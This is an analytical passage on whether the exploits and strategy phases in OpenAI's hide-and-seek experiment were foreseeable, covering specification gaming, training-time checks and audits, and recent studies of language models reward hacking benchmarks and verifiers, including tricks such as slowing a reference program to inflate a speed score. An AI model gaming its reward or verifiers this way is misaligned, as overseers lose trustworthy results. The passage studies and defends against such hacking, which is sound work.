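The hide-and-seek team knew at least part of this history by the time it published. In the passage on exploits, Baker and colleagues cite the collection by Lehman and colleagues and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that discusses agents that earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend. They also place their work in the tradition of Sims's creatures and thank Jeff Clune, one of the collection's lead authors, for comments. This doesn't show that anyone on the team had an exploit in mind before training began, because authors often add citations when they write up their results.

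The collections also don't show how likely an exploit was. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so nobody sent in an experiment in which the agents behaved as expected. The amount of training is a better reason for a high estimate. An accident that happens once in a million games will happen about 458 times in 458 million games, and training can reinforce it each time. Given the precedents and the amount of training, an observer could reasonably have put the chance of at least one exploit at 80 or 90 per cent.

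### Naming the exploit in advance

The reward gives some guidance about which exploits to expect. A simulator may contain hundreds of small errors, but in hide-and-seek an error is worth something only if it changes who can see whom. An observer could have used this to write a fairly short list of suspicions:

- An agent or object might pass through a wall.
- An agent might get over a wall without climbing a ramp in the normal way.
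- An agent or object might leave the arena.
- The simulator might get lines of sight wrong, so that agents are hidden when they should be visible.

The three behaviours OpenAI reported match the first three items on the list, and there is no report of the fourth. That would be a good record for a list made from the rules alone, but anyone writing the list now already knows which behaviours were reported. A list written in 2018 might have been longer and less accurate.

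From the rules alone, the observer could also have predicted that hiders would want to get ramps out of the arena if there were any way to do it, and that seekers shut out of a fort would use any source of height they could find. On the illustrative figures used earlier for ramp defence, taking the ramps away from seekers who use them is worth 208 points a game to each hider.

Whether a ramp goes through a corner depends on the thickness of the wall, the force of the push, the length of the time step and the settings of the contact model. The designers had all these numbers, but to predict the result they would have had to follow the ramp, the agent and both walls through many steps of the calculation, which amounts to running the simulator by hand. The exact manoeuvre is therefore a plausible case of Bedau's weak emergence, as is the "right angle" in the ramp launch. Endless running is different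 because a designer needs only the rules, a head start and a speed to see that it works.

The designers also faced a psychological obstacle. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that the underlying problem with simulator bugs is a "failure of abstraction". Designers make assumptions about how the simulated world works, often without realizing it. Somebody who puts a wall in an arena thinks of it as impassable, but the program contains only a set of forces that usually stop things from passing. To predict ramp removal, the designers would have had to think of the wall in terms of those forces.

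### Is "some exploit will appear" too vague?

A sceptic could reasonably give no credit for predicting that agents would exploit something, because researchers who watch thousands of games will sooner or later see something strange that they can call an exploit. Wu's remark that systems of this kind always have flaws would have been just as true if the agents had done three different things.

The word "exploit" is also used loosely, which makes the problem worse. Baker and colleagues apply it to box surfing, which obeys the simulator's laws of motion. Krakovna's list describes all four behaviours as exploits of the physics simulator, although a hider who runs away with a box isn't taking advantage of a physics error. If every unintended behaviour counts as an exploit, the prediction is hardly more specific than "something will surprise us".

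But an observer could have made a more specific prediction: "During training, agents will gain reward by moving something through a wall or out of the arena." Anyone could have checked this, and it could have turned out false. It wasn't obvious either. Two months after OpenAI published evidence that the simulator sometimes allowed such things, Quanta Magazine still described it as preventing them.

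A rough forecast can be enough to act on. Suppose that a boundary penalty takes an hour to write, and that hiders who run away would ruin a five-day (120-hour) training run. If the penalty does no other harm, it is worth adding as soon as the chance of their running away is more than 1 in 120. A designer doesn't need to know whether the hiders would take a box with them, or which way they would go. The House of Lords required no more detail than this in the case of the exploding lamp. It held that burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury, even though nobody could have foreseen how these burns would happen.

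The same reasoning supports a penalty for taking objects out of the arena, and an automatic warning whenever a ramp crosses the boundary or an agent rises higher than a ramp should allow. These measures take little effort, and each covers many exploits that nobody has thought of yet. The general prediction therefore deserves credit, though less than a prediction of the corner trick would have.

Designers can expect agents to exploit flaws in the physics without knowing which part to repair. They can repair a flaw only after somebody has found it, and others may remain. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists corrected their model to forbid this, the program found another arrangement with an excellent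 score that broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

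## Could anyone have predicted the order, the timing and the last phase?

Anyone who already had the list of six strategies could have put them in nearly the right order, because most of them are useful only after an earlier one has appeared. The timing was much harder to predict, because the rules give almost no indication of how many million episodes each phase would take. The team first expected ramp defence to be the last phase and was wrong. It later forecast that six phases is probably the limit, but that forecast has had no real test.

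### How much of the order was forced?

Six strategies can appear in 720 orders, but the rules and the reward make nearly all of these implausible. Chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence come in that order because each of the last three counters the one before it. Surfing also comes after ramp use, because a seeker has to climb a ramp to surf, and surf defence comes after surfing.

That leaves three orders, which differ only in whether ramp defence comes before box surfing, just after it, or after surf defence. The order that occurred is the most natural of the three, because while the ramps are loose, a seeker can drag one to the fort and has no need to ride a box there.

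The reward, rather than the physics, forces this order. Hiders can lock the ramps from the first game, and they might have started doing so by accident. If they had got into the habit of locking everything within reach while learning to build forts, the ramps would have been out of use before any seeker learned to climb one, and ramp use might never have become a phase. An observer should therefore have been confident about the order but not certain.

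Ordering the strategies is also much easier when they are already known. An observer who hadn't thought of box surfing couldn't have included it, and would have expected the sequence to end with ramp defence, as the team did.

### Why the gaps were so uneven

After fort building, the seekers took about 75 million more episodes to discover a new strategy, and the hiders countered it after about 10 million more. The seekers' next strategy took about another 270 million episodes, and the hiders' counter took about 78 million. An observer could have predicted that the hiders would be faster, since they already knew how to lock things, while the seekers had to find a long series of moves that earned no reward until the end.

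The same reasoning would probably have led the observer to expect surf defence about as quickly as ramp defence, but it took nearly eight times as long. A seeker needs only one loose box to surf, so locking a few more boxes may have barely increased the hiders' reward. Surfing may also have worked too rarely at first to give hiders much reason to change.

Predicting the number of episodes is harder still, because small errors in estimating probabilities compound. Suppose a discovery needs eight moves in a row, and an agent makes each one by chance with probability *p*. The expected wait is 1/*p*⁸ episodes, which is 100 million if *p* is 0.1, 232 million if *p* is 0.09, and 25.6 billion if *p* is 0.05. Nobody could have estimated such probabilities to within a factor of two from a description of the game, and an error of that size changes the expected wait 256-fold.

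How long a strategy takes to appear also depends on where the agents start. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player earns a reward only by winning *n* rounds in a row. A learner that explores at random succeeds about once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If it practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the experience it needs grows only in proportion to *n*. Hide-and-seek's random starting positions sometimes give agents a similar head start, but an observer would have had to know how often this happens to predict the timing.

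Because box surfing appeared only after a long gap, OpenAI would have had about an 83 per cent chance of missing it if it had stopped training at a random point in the first 458 million episodes, and would then have published at most four phases. The experiment is known for its surprises in good part because OpenAI paid for several more days of computing.

Even the published times are uncertain. Baker and colleagues give two figures for when ramp defence began, 110 million and 132.3 million episodes. The difference is more than twice the shortest gap between phases, the one between ramp use and ramp defence. The researchers don't explain it, but they may have used different runs or a different test for when a phase had begun.

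### Changes to the training that the rules don't show

An observer who knew every rule of the game would still have needed facts about the training to predict how far the agents would get. For example, OpenAI says in its blog post that runs with small batches never reached ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", although they may only have been slow.

Another example is the value function, a second network that estimates how much reward an agent can still expect. Training uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. In the standard set-up, the value function received information about the whole arena, including things hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing, even though the game and the information they had while playing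 were unchanged.

Other changes affected only how quickly the phases appeared. Agents with separate networks still went through all six phases, but needed more episodes than agents that shared one. Reducing the guaranteed number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the experience agents needed. An observer might have guessed that long boxes make forts easier to build, but the type of lock looks like a minor detail.

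### Fewer walls, fewer phases

Baker and colleagues also made the arena less random, one feature at a time, while keeping the batch size the same.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Rooms and walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
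| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The researchers conclude that randomness helps new strategies emerge. Someone who had followed OpenAI's earlier work might have predicted the opposite, because in that work simulated footballers failed to learn to kick when their starting positions varied too much.

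The table supports a narrower conclusion, though. Fixing the number and shapes of the boxes didn't change the number of phases, and neither did reducing each team to one agent, as long as there were walls. The number of phases fell sharply when the walls were removed, but removing them changes the game as well as making it less random, because a fort in the open needs more boxes.

Team size mattered only when there were no walls, perhaps because a movable shield works best in the open against a single seeker. An observer could have worked out that a shield was a serious alternative to the fort in one-on-one games, but would have struggled to predict which one the hiders would learn.

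The strategies were easier to predict in the simpler arena, which the researchers call the quadrant environment. It has one fixed room with one or two doors, and both boxes start inside, so hiders learned to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them there.

In this version, the hiders responded to ramp use by pulling the ramp indoors, which could take teamwork. In one game, a hider fetched the ramp while its teammate dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over. The seekers then have nothing to climb or ride. An observer could have predicted from the list of objects alone that this version would probably end with the fourth phase.

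### What happened when the team added food

Baker and colleagues also tried three games with food. The paper explains what each was meant to encourage, so these games give a better record of the team's predictions than the main game does.

In the simplest version with food, five pellets lay close together in the middle of the arena. Hiders could eat only after the preparation phase and while they were all hidden, and each pellet could provide a point per time step. The researchers wanted to see whether hiders would build their forts closer to the food, and they did. Training went through the first four phases, and hiders ate more whenever their forts became more secure.

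In the second game, three hiders had eight long boxes in an open arena. There was one piece of food at a time. When a hider ate it, another appeared somewhere in a central square, so hiders had to enclose the whole square to be sure of reaching it safely. The result depended sharply on the size of the square:

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's | What hiders learned | Samples of experience |
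|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | a fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| 1/5 | a fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| 1/4 | a small fort for themselves, ignoring the food | – |

Making the square 20 per cent wider tripled the training needed, and widening it by another 25 per cent produced a different strategy. Anybody could have predicted that a larger fort would be harder to build, but not the width at which hiders would give up building one.

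The team's predictions failed most clearly in the food protection game, where hiders trapped the seekers instead of building a large fort around the food. The game had three hiders, two seekers, seven long boxes and fifty food pellets scattered over a central square two-thirds the size of the arena. Being seen no longer mattered. Whenever a seeker collected a pellet, each seeker gained 3 points and each hider lost 3, so a hider could lose up to 150.

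A game lasted 200 time steps. Seekers couldn't move for the first 100, and hiders couldn't move for the last 60. The hiders therefore couldn't stand guard until the end and needed a barrier that would hold without them.

The hiders worked as a team to trap the seekers. They searched the arena for the motionless seekers, and two hiders pushed them into a corner while the third followed at a distance. When they had finished pushing, the third quickly brought a box to close the trap, leaving its teammates room to get out. The hiders also learned to use two long boxes so that the seekers couldn't escape.

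Some arithmetic would have cast doubt on the expected fort. If the central square was two-thirds as wide as the arena, a wall around it would be about 2.7 arena widths long. Seven boxes could form that wall only if each was longer than a third of the arena's width. Even in the second game, where hiders had eight boxes, they gave up on a square that needed a wall only one arena width long. A smaller fort would still have saved some food, but enclosing two seekers in a corner takes very little wall, because the arena's walls form two of the sides.

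An observer who asked what hiders could do to opponents who can't move for half the game would therefore have had a good chance of thinking of this kind of trap. But the same question suggests the same trap in ordinary hide-and-seek, where it never became a phase. The rules don't make it obvious which of the two games the prediction would be right for.

### Would the same phases appear again?

The main results come from three training runs, which is enough to show that the six phases were not a fluke but too few to show that they were inevitable. If box surfing appeared in only half of all runs, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing it in all three.

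The best evidence comes from *AutoDIME* (2022), a later OpenAI project by one of the original researchers and a colleague. Kanitscheider and Edwards enlarged the quadrant arena from 6 to 9 metres and ran each version of the training at least eight times. With ordinary random starting positions, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60 per cent of the runs, and hiders learned to defend against it in 25 per cent. The rules and settings were the same each time, so even someone who had watched one complete run could easily have been wrong about the next.

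Kanitscheider and Edwards also trained a "teacher", a program that chose where the boxes and the ramp started. In one version, they rewarded it for finding games in which the agents badly misjudged their own future score, a sign that they still had something to learn. Every run with this teacher reached ramp defence. The agents had been capable of learning the strategies all along, and whether they did so in a given run had depended on chance.

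The original arena probably produced ramp defence more reliably than this. If each run had only a one-in-four chance of reaching it, all three runs would have done so about once in 64 attempts. Kanitscheider and Edwards had made their arena larger partly to make lucky discoveries rarer.

The most faithful reproduction is by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, who used OpenAI's arena, network and training settings on their own computing system. Their agents went through the first four phases and reached the fourth, ramp defence, up to five times faster than OpenAI's, partly because they needed fewer games. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a more efficient system, in which agents learned less often from out-of-date experience. The rules and published settings therefore do not determine how many games the agents need.

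They also doubled the area of the arena, and the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence with the same computing power. An observer could have guessed that the agents would take longer, since they had to carry things farther in the same time.

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, agents also went through four phases, but they needed half as much experience as with ordinary self-play because the method restarts games from positions where agents are learning quickly. Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, worked on both this project and the one by Mei and colleagues, so their results are useful but not fully independent confirmation.

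*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) was a more independent attempt, but it changed too much to settle the question. Its agents could fly, so Kamal and colleagues left out the ramps. They also rewarded hiders directly for blocking doors and windows, and made the arena harder in four stages. Running, chasing and a form of fort building reappeared, but without the staged arena, hiders only learned to run away. Kamal and colleagues count seekers flying up through a window as ramp use, which is a loose use of the term. They also report much faster learning than OpenAI's, but they compare their own time steps with OpenAI's episodes, which are 240 steps each.

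Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game in a fast engine called Madrona, described in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*. The engine simulated 1.9 million time steps per second on one graphics card. They estimated from the engine's speed that the 115 billion steps needed for all the phases would take about a day and a half. They did not report training agents through the phases, so this was not a reproduction, though it could be mistaken for one. They also refer to seven phases, which seems to be a slip.

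Even a full run in their version might not produce the same strategies. According to its project page, the Madrona engine has its own basic physics library instead of MuJoCo. Surfing would depend on whether the new version kept the original rules for moving and grabbing, and exploits that relied on how MuJoCo handles contact between objects might well disappear.

The pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* (2026) saw only images of the arena and kept written notes on what they learned from earlier games. They built shelters before they used ramps, as OpenAI's agents had, but the two milestones were only about 30 games apart. This suggests that the order can stay the same even when the timing changes completely. *AgentGarten* describes no ramp defence or box surfing.

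None of these projects reports box surfing or surf defence, but most of them used a different arena or measured progress only as far as ramp defence, so this isn't evidence against either phase. The evidence for the two most famous phases therefore still comes only from OpenAI's own runs. A full repeat is difficult because OpenAI published the arena's code but not its large-scale training system. In May 2024, a user asked on OpenAI's page for the code whether anyone could reproduce the training, and the question is still listed as open.

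### Is six the limit?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that the range of strategies in the arena is bounded and "likely will not surpass the six modes" without changes to the game. This counts as a forecast because a longer run could prove it wrong.

There is a good argument that the last phase was predictable. Once the hiders have built a closed fort and locked every ramp and spare box, the seekers have nothing left to move. They can still climb a locked ramp, but that doesn't help them get in. No counter to this defence is apparent from the rules.

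But the defence was often incomplete, and the hiders' average reward was still falling after they discovered it. They therefore had a strong incentive to find something quicker than locking up to nine boxes. They could have turned both ramps so that nobody could climb them, for example, or trapped the seekers as they did in the food protection game. Even a bounded set of strategies can contain many more than six, and a more reliable version of one of the physics exploits might also have become a seventh phase.

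The team also had little time to see whether anything else would happen. At the measured pace, the five days of training that Baker described would cover about 467 million episodes, so the main runs seem to have ended soon after surf defence appeared. Since the agents had earlier gone about 270 million episodes before finding something new, a few million episodes without a new strategy are very weak evidence that they had finished finding them.

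The forecast has not been refuted since 2019, mainly because nobody is known to have tested it. Reproductions that stop at the fourth phase can't show whether there is a seventh. By Shacklett and colleagues' estimate, a run ten times as long as the original would take about two weeks on a single graphics card. It would use a physics engine other than MuJoCo, so it couldn't rule out further exploits in MuJoCo. But a new strategy based on the boxes, ramps and locks would refute the forecast.

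## Could testing before or during training have revealed the surprises?

Testing would probably have revealed the surprising strategies, though no single test would have caught them all. A programmer who asked the right question could have found box surfing in an afternoon, and a simple alarm would have detected the first ramp to leave the arena. A test that finds one of these can easily miss the other, because box surfing comes from the game's rules and ramp removal comes from the physics engine.

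No known published study has tried any of these tests on hide-and-seek. The verdicts in the table are therefore inferred from the rules and the released code, and the costs are rough guesses.

| Method | Box surfing | Ramp removal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the action code | likely to find it | likely to miss it | an afternoon |
| People trying to break the game | good chance | some chance | a few days |
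| Automatic checks during training | likely to miss it | would catch the first case | a few hours to write |
| Training an agent to break the game | good chance, if the ramps are locked | good chance | several days |

### Reading the action code

The reader lists every force that the code can apply to an agent and asks what receives the equal and opposite force. For the move action, nothing in the arena receives it. The reader then asks what an agent can be attached to while that force acts, and the possibilities include a box the agent is standing on. Finally, the reader has to see why a seeker would want a moving platform, which is easy for anyone who has already thought of forts.

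This search would also falsely flag ordinary walking, which uses the same force, and the lock, which holds a box still however hard anyone pushes.

The inspection would not reveal ramp removal. MuJoCo applies equal and opposite contact forces to the ramp and the wall, so no force lacks a reaction. The reader might notice that hiders aren't penalized for getting a ramp out of the arena, but not that a ramp could pass through a wall.

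### Letting people play

Suppose a tester plays as a seeker outside a sealed fort, with both ramps locked and a few boxes loose. The tester can drag a box to a ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. If told to try every action in every place, the tester would then grab the box, push, and find that it moves with them on top. They might never try this if told only to win, because a person can't move a real crate while standing on it.

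Discovering ramp removal through testing would have taken more persistence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, hiders had to shove the ramps through walls at a certain angle. If the trick worked over only 2 degrees out of 90, a tester choosing angles at random would need about 45 shoves on average. Someone who suspected a flaw in the walls could do that in an hour, but few people would keep going that long without a reason.

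Testers can't rely on finding glitches by accident, either. If a game lasts half a minute, ten people each playing for eight hours would get through 9,600 games and have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a glitch that occurs once in 100,000 games. The agents played nearly 48,000 times as many games.

### Automatic checks during training

A boundary check compares every object's position with the edge of the arena at each step. It would catch ramp removal the first time it happened, perhaps long before hiders learned to do it on purpose. The check would need to allow some margin, because hiders in the ramp defence phase park ramps at the edge, and a strict limit might flag thousands of harmless games.

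A height check would probably catch the ramp launch, in which seekers shot upwards off a ramp. It would miss surfing, because a surfing seeker gains height by climbing a ramp in the normal way.

An energy check would miss surfing too, because the energy balances. In the earlier example, a force of 60 newtons moved a seeker and its box 4.5 metres in three seconds, which takes 60 × 4.5 = 270 joules of work. Friction used up 40 × 4.5 = 180 joules. The other 90 became kinetic energy, which for 20 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second is ½ × 20 × 3² = 90 joules. A momentum check would detect the missing reaction force, but it would go off whenever any agent moved.

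Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved, which rose only slightly when surfing began. Recording how long each agent spent off the floor would have been better. Surfing would probably have raised that time noticeably, and a designer could have thought of measuring it without thinking of surfing.

Developers of language models now use similar checks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 training environments. The developers look for events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results, and for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files. They also inspect the three best sessions in each environment.

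In hide-and-seek, inspecting the highest-scoring sessions would probably have missed surfing. A seeker scores close to +144 when the hiders fail to hide, while the surfer in the earlier example scored +24. Audits at that pace could still have helped, because two to three days passed between ramp defence and surfing.

A language model could also review the games, but it would be unreliable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested models on 517 records of programming work. Some records contained reward hacking, in which the agent earned reward without doing the intended task. The best model detected 45 per cent of the hacks when it judged records one at a time, and 63 per cent when it could compare several.

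### Training an agent to break the game

Designers can reward agents directly for finding exploits, rather than waiting for competition to make the exploits worthwhile. At the games company Electronic Arts, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues used learning agents to find exploits and unintended mechanics in several types of game (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The same group rewarded agents for novelty so that they would reach more of a large map (*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021).

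A more recent case shows the main difficulty, which is that repeated training runs can keep finding the same few strategies. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Twenty ordinary training runs found only two strategies in total. The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a shot within two metres of an earlier agent's shot of the same type. This produced many more strategies, six of which matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Ten rounds of this training took 14 hours on one PC.

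To test for box surfing, a designer could reward a lone seeker for getting inside a sealed fort. With loose ramps, the seeker would learn only ordinary ramp use, so the designer would have to lock them, which has the same effect as withholding reward for a known shot. Some games could start with the seeker on a ramp or on top of a box to make discovery easier. The seeker might then learn to surf, or it might line up boxes and walk across them, in which case the designer could rule that out and train again.

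For ramp removal, the reward could be the ramp's distance from the centre of the arena. After pushing the ramp to the outer wall, the hider would have a reason to keep pushing, because every extra centimetre would increase the reward. Training could gradually lead it to the best corner and angle, even if the designer hadn't suspected a flaw in the walls beforehand.

A smaller or simpler run of the whole game would have been much less useful. In Baker and colleagues' runs with small batches, the agents never reached ramp defence, and in those without walls they never got past it, so neither would have revealed surfing. When the team rewarded agents for novelty, they moved boxes most if only new box positions counted, and much less if the reward covered everything they observed. But the researchers measured how far objects moved, not whether agents rode on them, so this didn't test for surfing.

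### Language models that look for loopholes

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to search environments for loopholes before anyone trains an agent in them. Nearly all of this work concerns programming and computer tasks, in which a program called a verifier decides whether an agent has succeeded.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent check the code of ten popular benchmarks (sets of test tasks) for eight common types of flaw. The agent reported 219 flaws and wrote working exploits for all ten benchmarks. On nine, the exploits scored nearly full marks without solving a single task. Some of the 219 flaws do harm only in combination with others, so not every one is a usable exploit.

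In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three models tried to cheat on 1,968 tasks. They saw the task descriptions but not the verifiers' code. This put them in much the same position as an outside observer of hide-and-seek, except that the models could also try things out. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. The researchers checked 49 of these by hand and found no false positives.

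Zhong and colleagues also compared attackers who could read the code with attackers who couldn't. One task asked for a fast program and scored it by dividing a reference program's running time by the new program's, so an attacker could raise the score by slowing down the reference program. None of the 49 attempts without the code used this trick, but attackers who had read the code used it twice. An attacker without the code could in principle have thought of it, just as a reader of the hide-and-seek rules could have thought of surfing.

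False alarms were a bigger problem in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). An older model found exploits in 22.4 per cent of 49 software-repair tasks, and a newer one found them in 57.8 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on which model is attacking. When the newer model couldn't see any of the correct fix, 28 of its 91 successful "exploits" were in fact the correct fix, which Rajan discovered by comparing them with the known solution. Models' claims that a new test would block an exploit were also unreliable, and 30 of 61 proved wrong when Rajan ran the tests.

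A prediction about hide-and-seek would be easier to check. If a model predicts that an agent can move a box while standing on it, a designer can put an agent on a box, apply the force and see whether the box moves. So even a list of predicted quirks in which nine out of ten were wrong might be useful.

Some developers already search this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a "hack agent" that probes environments for leaks and weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that repairs made with weaker models also make stronger attackers succeed less often, but leaves using this method during training to future work.

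### Predicting which loophole agents will use

Finding a loophole doesn't show that a learner will use it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a way to predict whether it will. The researchers trained a small language model on maths problems, with another model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone bracket. The small model almost never wrote nonsense answers like these, so the researchers first taught it 14 kinds, in different amounts.

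They then calculated each kind's exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn reward:

exposure = 256 × *p* × *a*

Here 256 is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of answers of this kind, and *a* is the share of those the judge accepts. If 4 per cent of answers are lone brackets and the judge accepts 60 per cent of them, the exposure is about 6.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of nonsense with the highest exposure came first. Forecasts based on the acceptance rate alone were right in only 6 of those runs. In further runs, the researchers recorded the forecasts before training. Those based on exposure were right in 3 of the 4 runs in which the researchers had blocked one kind of nonsense, and in all 6 in which they had taught only two kinds. High exposure could still be a false alarm on easy problems,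 where kinds with an exposure as high as 9.4 never took hold.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted when cheating would take over, which they defined as the training step when at least half of a model's answers exploit a known loophole. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to forecast runs of a larger one. The predicted median step for each training set-up differed from the actual median by 11.3 per cent on average. The starting rate of cheating was not enough to predict the timing.

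Neither method would have predicted box surfing at the start of training. Untrained seekers can't climb ramps, so their rate of accidental surfing would have been close to zero. Lyu and colleagues' measure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several of their runs another one later took over. A designer could have measured the rate again once hiders had learned ramp defence, but only if the designer had already thought to count surfing. *SimHack* needs earlier runs in which the exploit has already appeared.

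### Why asking a current model proves little

A language model that is given the rules of hide-and-seek and asked what the agents will do may answer "ride the boxes" only because the published results were in its training data. The paper, the blog post, the code and many news articles have been online since 2019, and language models are trained on large amounts of web text. Changing the names in the rules wouldn't help much, because few other games have lockable boxes, ramps and a head start for one side.

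The wording of the question can also give away part of the answer. Asking a model for "surprising" strategies reveals that there were some, which the designers did not know in 2019.

One way to test whether a model's prediction comes from memory is to change a rule that the strategy depends on. For example, if the description says that agents can push themselves only while touching the floor, surfing is impossible, and a model that still predicts it is probably repeating its training data. If the model drops the prediction, it has at least taken the rule into account, but it might not have predicted surfing without accounts of it in its training data.

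The pretrained players in *AgentGarten* don't show whether the strategies could have been foreseen either. They may also have learned about OpenAI's results during pretraining, and they were playing the game rather than predicting what would happen in it.

### A fair test

A fair test needs games that nobody has trained agents on, with new objects and new rules. Replacing boxes with barrels would not be enough. The designers should build the games after the models' training data cutoff and keep them private until all forecasts have been recorded.

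Each forecaster, human or machine, would receive either a written description or the full code, so the test would also measure how much the code helps. Another group could try the simulator without seeing any trained agents. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a similar setup, in which models explore an unfamiliar grid world and are then tested on what they have learned about its rules.

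The forecasters would list possible strategies, and the organisers would merge the lists. Each forecaster would then give every strategy a probability of appearing within a stated number of games. The organisers would record these forecasts before training, along with a definition of what counts as a match. Judges who don't know who predicted what would compare the forecasts with the results.

The scoring has to penalise false predictions as well as reward correct ones. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the strategy appears and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose 4 of 20 listed strategies appear. A forecaster who gave all 20 a 90 per cent chance scores (4 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.65. One who gave them all a 20 per cent chance scores (4 × 0.64 + 16 × 0.04) / 20 = 0.16. Both listed every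 strategy that appeared, but the first scores worse because they also expected the 16 that didn't. The organisers should separately count the strategies that nobody listed, since the Brier score leaves those out.

The test would need more than one game, because one might produce only five or six strategies. Ten games with three long training runs each would be more useful. If each run took a day and a half on one graphics card, as Shacklett and colleagues estimated for their version of hide-and-seek, the test would take about 45 days on one card, or four and a half days on ten.
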